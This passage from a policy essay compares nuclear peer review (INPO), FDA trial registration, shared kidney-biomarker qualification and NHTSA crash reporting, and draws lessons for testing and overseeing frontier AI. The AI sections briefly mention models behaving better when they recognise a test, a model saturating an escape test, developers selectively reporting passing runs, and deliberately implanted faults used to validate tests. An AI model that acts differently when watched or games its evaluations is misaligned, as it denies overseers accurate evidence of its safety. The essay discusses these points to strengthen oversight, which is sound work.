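INPO measures plants against its own performance objectives, which according to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, are broader than the NRC's rules and demand more than the legal minimum. These objectives are the industry's clearest case of shared experience becoming a standard. Training is another case. INPO began accrediting the utilities' training programmes in the 1980s, and the NRC at first relied on that accreditation instead of writing a rule. In 1990 a federal court held that Congress had mandated binding requirements, and the NRC issued them in 1993.

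### Why the chief executives listened

After each inspection, INPO gives the site a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president shows all the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a closed meeting. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and most of the rest had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had last given one in the late 1980s. At the dinner after the meeting, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 in front of all the guests and did not mention the others.

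Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures the plants against damage and lost output, adds a financial incentive by charging lower premiums to sites with good grades. It is allowed to see the grades but not keep copies. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight. The oil spill commission thought such a utility would probably lose its coverage, though no utility had tried this.

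The best-known explanation of why competent executives accepted all this is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), in which the political scientist Joseph Rees describes a surprisingly successful form of self-regulation that he calls communitarian. The title refers to the executives' belief after Three Mile Island that an accident at any plant could ruin them all, so a well-run utility had a selfish reason to care about a badly run one. In the reporting inequality, a company's own benefit (B) now included some of the benefit to everyone else, and confidentiality lowered the risk (q).

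Part of this dependence is written into law. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, and each could now owe more than $150 million per reactor. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, argues that the Act had made operators one another's insurers and that they realised this because of Three Mile Island.

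Shared reputation alone was not always enough. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not respond adequately. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. More than two years of pressure from peers had failed before the regulator ordered the plant closed, although the oil spill commission treats the episode as the moment when INPO proved its power.

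INPO and the NRC have formally cooperated since the early 1980s. They meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. INPO can therefore threaten a stubborn member with a report to the regulator as well as embarrassment. In one dispute in the first half of the 1990s, INPO accused NRC staff of interfering in the management of plants, and the agency's chairman asked for an independent review, according to Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review*.

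### Secret from the public, open to the regulator

In 1984 a campaign group called the Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for INPO's event reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts confidential commercial information. Under a 1974 test, commercial information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would seriously harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC had trouble meeting the first condition because it admitted that it could order its licensees to hand over the reports.

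The case lasted eight years. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit voted seven to four to keep the old test for information that companies must provide and create a new one for information they volunteer. Under the new test, volunteered commercial information is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. INPO never released its reports publicly, so they stayed secret. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the Department of Justice. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the old test's requirement to show competitive harm, so information that companies must provide can now also qualify if they keep it private and the government has promised to do the same. A test result that an AI developer gave CAISI in confidence would probably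 be protected too.

The case for secrecy is that people speak more freely in confidence. A lower court had preferred voluntary reports to those extracted "under compulsion in circumstances less conducive to candor, accuracy, and timeliness". The majority called it common sense that a company will stop cooperating once the government has published what it said in confidence. This is plausible, and the FAA's experience with pilots supports it, but the court had no direct evidence that INPO's sources would have stopped sharing information. In 1991 a panel of the same court had asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on this question, but the full court set that decision aside and decided the case without the testimony.

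In her dissent, Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg favored publication partly because the reports and the NRC's reactions to them would show how well the agency was doing its job. She also objected that the new test let a company make unwelcome facts confidential by never publishing them. She cited a lawsuit in which a court, applying the old test, had ordered the Food and Drug Administration to release animal tests and complaint surveys that reflected badly on silicone breast implants. A manufacturer would not customarily publish such material, so the new test might have kept it hidden.

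Critical Mass also alleged that the NRC had planned much wider compulsory reporting and dropped the plan when INPO offered a voluntary system. The majority replied that the Act does not require an agency to regulate in whatever way gives the public the most information. That answers the legal point, but if the allegation was true, the public would have had a much better chance of seeing the reports under the NRC's original plan.

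The General Accounting Office's *Nuclear regulation* (1991) found that the NRC had occasionally not issued its own public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry. This avoided duplicate work but left the public without the warning. Walsh, co-chair of a group that wanted to close the Nine Mile One plant in New York, made a broader complaint, writing that an industry body had become the industry's watchdog and eliminated the public scrutiny guaranteed by law.

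Aviation's reporting system avoids some of this conflict by publishing reports without names. Anonymity would be harder for INPO, because there are few plants, and engineers could often recognise one from its equipment. It would be harder still for frontier AI, where a description of the model might be enough to identify the company.

### Better figures and several possible causes

American reactors run far more reliably than they did in 1980. The capacity factor is the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the national average was 56% in 1980, 58% in 1985, 66% in 1990, 88% in 2000 and 91% in 2010. A typical reactor shut down automatically several times a year in the early 1980s, but less than once a year by the 2000s. The oil spill commission reports that a measure of radiation safety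 has improved sixfold since the 1980s.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no American plants outside INPO to compare with its members. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Operators learned to refuel faster and less often, and owners closed some of the worst plants, which by itself raised the average. In the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and new owners took over many reactors and earned money only when those reactors ran.

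The timing fits only loosely with the idea that INPO raised the capacity factor. The capacity factor barely moved in the institute's first five years, and most of the increase came in the 1990s. Several of the other causes belong to the same decade, so the increase does not establish that INPO became effective after Peach Bottom. Automatic shutdowns are better evidence of safety than capacity factors, because each one means that something has gone wrong. A high capacity factor can conceal a danger, since a plant that postpones an inspection produces more electricity.

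This happened at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the near miss in 1977. In March 2002, workers found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold the coolant in.

This time the operator had been warned. The industry had known for years that boric acid corrodes steel, and in 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked operators of vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its next refuelling. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency agreed to let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced this decision. In 2006 FirstEnergy's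 nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

INPO's teams had been visiting the plant for two decades. Because INPO's grades are confidential, the public could not see the plant's rating or tell whether anyone had ignored a poor one. After the failure, an industry advisory group and INPO staff wrote INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), so the failure did change a standard. But peer review had not stopped a company that had a financial reason to delay and was willing to mislead its regulator.

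### Are AI developers hostages of each other?

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology have little to do with power plants. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) sorted 43 works into four groups by subject: early control of the technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. The last group is the newest. In it, Ortega proposes that AI developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents.

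Critics of the analogy object that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies dominate AI, that the technology changes quickly, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because we also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The objection about detection matters much more for a treaty between hostile states than for a body like INPO, whose members let the inspectors in. The other three are directly relevant to whether AI developers could copy INPO.

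Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected regulators of frontier AI to deal with 5 to 10 large companies. This small number is an advantage, because their chief executives would be easier to bring together than INPO's 26.

AI companies share a reputation only in part. A customer who loses confidence in one chatbot can switch to another, so an ordinary failure at one company may help its competitors. After a catastrophe, however, governments would probably restrict all the developers at once. The companies therefore have a strong common interest in preventing the worst accidents but a much weaker one in preventing everyday failures. The utilities also created INPO only after an accident had frightened them, and they were lucky that it released so little radiation.

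Rivalry between AI companies is a bigger obstacle. In 1980 most utilities sold electricity in their own territories and did not compete for customers. INPO survived the arrival of competition in many electricity markets, so its members do not have to be monopolies. But they all sell the same electricity, and few customers choose a supplier for its reactor design. An AI engineer lent to a competitor for two weeks could learn about training methods worth a great deal of money. Retired staff or a permanent inspectorate could carry out the inspections instead, although lessons would then spread more slowly.

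American law does not require a licence to train or release an AI model, so no regulator has a power like the NRC's to close Peach Bottom. As a substitute, Belfield suggests that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. This depends on frontier models still needing enormous computing power, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms could undermine it. Governments could also create the shared fate by law. If all frontier developers had to contribute to the damages from a catastrophe, as reactor owners must, each would have a reason to worry about the most careless. Hatz's review includes work on nuclear liability as a precedent for AI, though insurers would find it much harder to price a risk with so little history.

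Peer inspection would also have to work differently because AI models change so quickly. INPO returns every two years to a reactor that may run for sixty, and a lesson about a valve stays useful as long as plants use that valve, but an AI model may be obsolete before a second visit. Inspectors would learn more of lasting value from how a company confines its agents, keeps its logs and responds to warnings, because these practices carry over from one model to the next.

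AI developers would also have to decide whether their inspection body may lobby. In the oil industry, the American Petroleum Institute both writes safety standards and argues against regulation. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes INPO's success partly to its exclusive focus on nuclear safety and its independence from its members. The standards body that AI developers are planning would need similar limits.

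Investment banks may be a closer match for AI developers than utilities are. Like AI developers, they are few, compete fiercely and change their products quickly. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission began a voluntary programme that left the largest banks to assess their own risks. The banks badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them, and in 2008 the agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

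## Registered trials and jointly written test methods in medicines

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it must submit its trial results and raw data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose statisticians check them. For every trial it intends to use in its application, it must also tell the agency in advance how it will measure and analyse the outcome. The company therefore can't quietly drop a failed trial or switch to a more flattering outcome after seeing the results. For decades, however, companies could do both in what they published for doctors.

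### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the journal articles on those trials. The trials covered 12 drugs and 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, the researchers used paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They searched for a journal article on each trial and, if they found none, asked the manufacturer. They found no publication for 23 of the 74 trials (31%).

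Whether a trial was published depended heavily on its result. In the table, a "questionable" trial is one the FDA considered neither positive nor clearly negative, for instance because it missed its main outcome but did well on several others.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
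| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive (94%). The FDA's files contained 74 trials, 38 of them positive (51%). Eleven articles presented some other favourable result as if it were the main one, and nine of these left out the failed main outcome.

Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between the average result on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the patients' scores. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's complete data, so the published figure was 32% higher. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. The published trials alone averaged 0.37 in the FDA's data, so roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap came from leaving out unpublished trials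 and 0.04 from the way authors reported the published ones.

The drugs still did better than placebo on average. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them. Unlike the regulator in the Boeing case, the FDA had the complete record when it approved the drugs, but the doctors who then prescribed them had only part of it.

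### Registration before the results are in

A trial registry is a public database in which organisers describe a trial at the start, including its main outcome. Anyone can later see whether the trial was published and whether the organisers switched to another main outcome. A registry also provides a count of all the tests, whatever they found, which a catalogue of incidents lacks.

The US government opened its trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* reports that since 2005 the leading medical editors' committee has required researchers to register a trial before enrolling participants if they want to publish in a member journal.

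In the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, Congress required a trial's sponsor, meaning the company, university or agency in charge, to register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and to post summary results within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The sponsor can obtain a delay in posting results if the FDA has not yet approved the product. The law covers many trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices. It excludes the earliest drug trials, small feasibility studies of devices and all observational studies, and most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside it, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Sponsors disagreed for years about which trials the law covered, until the government settled the question with a detailed rule that took effect in January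 2017.

Reporting has improved since then, at least for antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journal articles reported 7 of 15 negative trials (47%) in line with the FDA's findings, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, so inflation of the effect size had fallen from 32% to about 21%. The number of trials is small, and one drug, vilazodone, accounts for much of what was still missing. Its manufacturers had published both of its positive trials and none of its five negative ones. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, so the law is not the only thing that changed.

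The results posted on a trial registry can differ from those published in a journal. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined late-stage trials published in prominent journals in 2016 and early 2017. It found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the article in 74% of them, a comparison that was possible only because the registry existed.

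### Fines that exist on paper

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *Lancet*, 2020) used a download of the whole registry to identify 4,209 trials whose results were legally due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them on time (40.9%) and 2,686 in total (63.8%). The share reported on time had not risen since July 2018. After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of universities and similar sponsors of meeting the deadline. The US government reported the smallest share of its trials on time, at 31.4%.

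The FDA could have fined sponsors more than $10,000 per trial for each day that results were overdue. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have raised over $4 billion by the time of their study, but they found no record of any fine. The agency had told them that it preferred voluntary compliance.

FDA (2024) gave fuller reasons when it answered a petition from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM). No software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff have to check confidential documents by hand. The agency must prove each violation, and the sponsor can demand a hearing and then appeal twice. The FDA wanted to use its limited staff time where it would most benefit public health, and refused to promise the 250 preliminary warning letters a year that UAEM had asked for. It also reported that it had found few violations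 in more than 430 inspections. That is hard to reconcile with the registry figures, unless inspected sponsors are much more careful than the rest.

The results since then do not favour the FDA's approach. On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. By its own analysis, 29.6% of the trials that very probably fell under the law had no results in the registry. DeVito and colleagues' figure for 2019 was 36%, but the two analyses may not have counted the same kinds of trial, so the actual improvement could be smaller or larger. As of July 2026, the FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed eight formal notices since 2021 and no penalties. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies received letters in October.

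Public pressure has not made up for this. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a campaign aimed at 39 sponsors with many overdue trials. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months, though it fell for some sponsors.

The reporting inequality explains most of this, because a fine deters only in proportion to the chance of having to pay it. According to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, the maximum fine had reached $14,724 per trial per day by 2025. That is about $5.4 million for a year's delay, but the chance of paying it has been so close to zero that the fine hardly matters. Most sponsors reported anyway, so the duty to report evidently has some effect without a penalty. It works least well on sponsors with something to hide, whose results the public most needs.

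The duty has worked much better where the sponsor wanted something from the FDA. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined trials behind successful applications to sell psychiatric and neurological drugs. Before the law applied, sponsors had posted results for 10 of 101 trials. Afterwards they posted results for all 41, in most cases within 30 days of the drug's approval. When companies apply, they must certify to the FDA that they have met the registry's requirements, and few would risk an approval over missing paperwork. The journal editors' rule works in the same way, because researchers who ignore it lose the publication, so neither the FDA nor the editors need to go to court.

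### Regulators and companies at one table

Disclosure reveals what a trial found, but somebody also has to decide how to run the tests. For medicines, regulators and companies write many of these methods together in the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded it in 1990, when companies often had to repeat tests to satisfy three different sets of rules. Regulators from Brazil, China and several other countries have since joined. A guideline goes through five steps:

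1. A working group of experts from regulators and industry agrees on a technical document.
2. The ICH assembly, which includes both sides, confirms the agreement. The regulators alone then endorse a draft guideline based on it.
3. Each regulator publishes the draft for comment in its own region, and the experts revise it.
4. The regulators adopt the final text, without a vote for industry.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own laws.

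Companies thus help to write the test but do not decide whether to adopt it. Some of the resulting standards are specific. Under a 1994 guideline on drugs for long-term use, for example, companies should treat at least 100 patients for a full year. If none suffers a serious side effect, the true yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%, by the rule of three (3/n, with n = 100).

Other guidelines are compromises. Before harmonisation, the FDA expected toxicity studies in dogs and other non-rodents to last 12 months, while European regulators accepted six. Regulators reviewed past studies in which damage had appeared late, and in 1998 ICH settled on nine months for most drugs. That may well have been the right answer scientifically, but it is also the exact midpoint between the two positions, so an outsider cannot easily tell how far the decision rested on evidence rather than bargaining.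 The sociologist John Abraham and other critics argue that harmonisation has loosened safety testing in the industry's favour.

Patients, practising doctors and academic researchers have no seats. They can comment at the third step, but by then the experts have agreed on a draft. This led to complaints about ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, which governs how researchers run and monitor trials. In 2016 more than a hundred academic researchers wrote in an open letter that ICH was revising the guideline without enough input from people who run non-commercial trials. They argued that it made trials more expensive without evidence that its demands protected patients. ICH consulted academics earlier in the next revision, which it adopted in January 2025. If patients and academics had been in the working group, they could have explained what the rules cost in a university hospital, which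 the companies had less reason to know. The committees that write European AI standards face a similar question about who gets a seat.

### Seven urine tests for kidney damage

ICH's members mostly turn existing knowledge into rules, whereas the members of the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, who were commercial rivals, had to produce the knowledge first.

Many experimental drugs damage the kidneys. Doctors and toxicologists traditionally watch for this by measuring creatinine and urea nitrogen in the blood, but these often rise only after the kidney has lost much of its capacity. A pathologist can see the damage earlier under a microscope, but this requires kidney tissue, which is much harder to get from a trial volunteer than from a laboratory rat. By the mid-2000s, several companies were working on urine tests that might detect the injury sooner. Each company had its own methods and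 data, and regulators had little reason to trust a test that only one company had tried.

The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit in Arizona that works closely with the FDA, set up the consortium in 2006. The companies agreed legal terms on confidentiality and intellectual property before sharing laboratory methods and results from rat studies. Scientists from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency advised them. Merck and Novartis supplied most of the kidney data. The studies relied largely on substances already known to harm the kidney, such as the cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin, so the companies had little need to reveal anything about the drugs they were developing.

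The researchers gave rats these substances at different doses. Other rats received substances that damage the liver but not the kidney, to check that a marker did not react to any sick animal. The researchers measured the candidate markers in urine and the two traditional ones in blood, and pathologists graded the kidney tissue. The pathologists' grade counted as the truth. For each marker M, the researchers then calculated

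AUC = P(M in an injured animal > M in an uninjured animal)

for one animal picked at random from each group. (AUC stands for area under the curve, after the graph from which statisticians read it.) A useless marker scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and a perfect one scores 1. The comparison with the blood tests mattered most, because a new marker has to add something to what toxicologists already use.

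Three of the markers, KIM-1, clusterin and albumin, were better than both blood tests at detecting injury to the kidney's tubules. Total protein, cystatin C and beta-2-microglobulin were better than the blood tests at detecting damage to the kidney's filters. The last marker, trefoil factor 3, falls when the tubules are injured and was useful alongside the older tests.

In 2008 the two agencies accepted all seven markers, but only as evidence of acute kidney damage in rat studies. Companies could submit the results alongside the blood tests, not in place of them. The agencies would decide case by case whether to accept the markers in human trials. They asked for more evidence on whether the markers return to normal as the kidney heals, and on how well findings in rats apply to people.

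This kind of decision is called qualification. The regulator concludes that a measure is reliable for a stated purpose, called its context of use, and any company can then use it for that purpose without defending it again. Congress wrote the procedure into law in 2016. In 2018, ten years after the decision on rats, the FDA qualified a panel of six urine markers, including three of the original seven, for early trials in healthy volunteers.

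Few cases show so directly how shared data changed a test. The regulators named the markers, stated what they could be used for and let every company use them. It is much harder to establish whether the markers have spared any patient kidney damage. Conditions also favoured sharing, because every member stood to gain from a better test and the data embarrassed nobody, since everyone already knew that cisplatin harms kidneys. In contrast, publishing the trials that Turner found missing would have reduced their owners' sales.

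### Registering and qualifying an AI test

AI developers could register their tests much as drug companies register trials. Suppose a developer runs a safety test on 20 versions of a model, none of which is safe, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the passing run will be misled. If the developer had to record the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the pass mark before starting, the other 19 runs would be visible too. Registration would also show how many attempts lay behind a reported rate of 0%.

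An AI registry would be much easier to cheat than a drug trial registry. A drug trial involves hospitals, ethics committees and often hundreds of patients, so a company would struggle to run one in secret and register it afterwards. An AI developer can run many tests in an afternoon, look at the scores and then register the test that went well. An AI registry would therefore need outside testers to run the tests, or auditors with access to the developer's logs. It would also have to keep some tasks sealed until after the test so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

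A duty to report all results also needs a boundary, because developers test their models constantly during training. The FDA's boundary is a sensible starting point. It covers every trial a company intends to use to support its application. The equivalent for AI would be every run of any test that the developer cites as evidence that a model is safe to release. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), who simulate how developers, testers and regulators influence one another in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, cite clinical trials as a field in which mandatory disclosure and audits steady the flow of information. The overdue trials suggest that somebody also has to enforce the duty. American regulators have no approval to withhold from an AI developer, but large customers could apply some pressure by refusing to buy a model without a complete test record.

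Qualification is the more interesting idea to borrow, because test designers rarely establish what a good score on an AI test predicts. Researchers can deliberately train a known fault into a model and use that model as cisplatin was used. Several laboratories would run the same test on faulty and sound models and calculate how well it distinguishes them, and no developer would have to hand over its latest product. The main weakness is that a deliberate fault may be easier to detect than one that arises by itself.

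Toxicologists could also check their tests against the kidney itself. Some AI failures have an equally plain outcome, such as whether an agent deleted a database. There is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe overall, so a regulator could qualify tests for particular failures long before it could qualify a test of general safety. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, a problem toxicologists did not have with rat kidneys.

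Speed is probably the hardest problem. Kidneys will work the same way in ten years, but a new model saturated the public version of UK AISI's escape test in about two months. A qualification procedure that takes years would approve tests for models no longer in use. A regulator could instead qualify a test for a few months at a time and have testers check it against newly made faulty models before each renewal.

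## Compulsory crash reports in automated driving

The FDA can withhold approval of a drug until the company has filed its results, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, does not approve new models. Carmakers certify that their own models meet the federal standards, and NHTSA looks for defects once the models are on the road. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and windshield wipers, but not how well a car drives itself. In June 2021, when automated cars were already on public roads but years before there was any standard for their driving, NHTSA ordered the companies behind them to report their crashes.

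### Who reports which crashes

NHTSA served its Standing General Order on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and makers of software and electronics, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order now names 106, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing it. The order does not require reports from drivers or from companies it does not name.

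Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must always pay attention. At Levels 3 to 5 the system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, although a Level 3 driver must take over when asked. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, imposes stricter duties on companies for Levels 3 to 5.

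| What happened | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
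| Nothing hit anything | No report | No report |

The duty applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Without that margin, a company could leave out crashes in which the system gave control back to the driver just before the impact. The five days begin when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts.

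The rules were stricter in 2021, when companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). NHTSA has amended the order three times, and the amendment that took effect in June 2025 made the largest cuts. It ended the one-day deadline, the monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and the reports of many minor collisions in which another driver hit an automated car. NHTSA expects the paperwork to take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

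A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes the reports every month and names the companies. A company may ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash, which is the part a test designer would most want to read. NHTSA refuses to keep the rest confidential because police reports already make such facts public.

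Companies that report crashes get none of the protection that American pilots get. They send their reports, under their own names, to NHTSA, which can force a recall. In terms of the reporting inequality, NHTSA does not reduce the expected penalty for reporting (q × L) and relies on the expected fine for not reporting (d × F) to outweigh it.

### Counts without miles

In its 2026 notice, NHTSA estimates that it will receive reports of about 3,704 Level 2 crashes and 5,425 crashes at Levels 3 to 5 each year. Most of these reports cannot be used to compare companies. By late 2024, Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes, including 40 of the 45 fatal ones, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. But Tesla also had more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collected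 more crash data from them in real time. A company whose cars do not transmit data may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, so a company that collects more data can look more dangerous.

Robotaxi operators watch their cars closely, so their crash counts are more complete. The larger problem is that companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far they drive, as NHTSA warns on the page that carries the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A company that reports 40 crashes may therefore have a lower crash rate than one that reports 10.

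| | Reported crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40 | 20 million | 2 |
| Company B, if it drove little | 10 | 2 million | 5 |
| Company B, if it drove a lot | 10 | 10 million | 1 |

The published reports fit either version of company B, so they cannot tell a reader which company is safer.

Total mileage would help but would not be enough, because some roads are harder to drive than others. Suppose both companies drive 10 million miles. A drives 9 million of them in cities, with 4 crashes per million, and 1 million on freeways, with 1 crash per million. B drives 2 million in cities, with 5 crashes per million, and 8 million on freeways, with 2 per million. A is safer on both kinds of road, yet it has 37 crashes to B's 26 because it drives mostly in cities. A fair comparison needs at least the mileage for each type of road.

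In the spring of 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the order. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, supported renewal and called the order the only existing mechanism of its kind. Other commenters proposed adding mileage or near misses to the reports. NHTSA declined, saying that the order provides early warning of defects and was never meant for comparing technologies, and that the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates.

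That answer is reasonable for defects, since a single report can be enough to start an investigation. It is inadequate for writing a standard, because a threshold has to be expressed as a rate. NHTSA also cited the burden on companies. This may be a real obstacle for privately owned Level 2 cars, but a robotaxi operator knows where each of its cars has been, and reporting monthly mileage would add very little work to the crash reports it already files. American aviation solved the same problem by pooling flight data alongside pilots' reports.

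### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, knocking her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

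The next day Cruise met officials from NHTSA and from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video but a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it. The DMV, however, maintained that it had seen only footage that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

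The written reports leave less room for dispute. Cruise had to send NHTSA a report within a day and an update on the tenth day, and it left the dragging out of both. An official who read them would have learned that a human driver had caused the accident and that the robotaxi had braked. The dragging was the part that mattered for safety, because any Cruise car might have done the same.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Within days the company stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a crash. Cruise later paid fines of $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors ended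 the robotaxi programme the following month, citing cost and competition.

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, and General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. A company that considered only the fines might well have decided to stay silent. Losing the permits, which California could take away, hurt Cruise far more.

NHTSA's settlement with Cruise also required the company to report how many vehicles it operated and how many miles they drove. The agency evidently considers mileage useful for supervising a company it no longer trusts, but it doesn't routinely ask other companies for it.

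### Waymo's own figures

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

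Waymo did the analysis itself, but outsiders can check part of it. Waymo must also report the crashes to NHTSA, and a false report can lead to penalties. Cruise avoided a conviction for filing one, but its settlement was expensive. The mileage figures come only from Waymo. The human benchmark involves the most judgement. Waymo starts from police records for the areas where it operates and adjusts them upwards, because many minor crashes are never reported to the police. A larger adjustment makes Waymo look better, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. If the true human figure were 67 crashes instead of 100, Waymo's 18 would still be 73% fewer.

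Waymo's 270 million miles are ample for judging injuries but too few to establish much about deaths, which are so rare. Even if its cars had driven all those miles without being in a fatal crash, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one in 90 million miles, which is close to the death rate for American driving as a whole.

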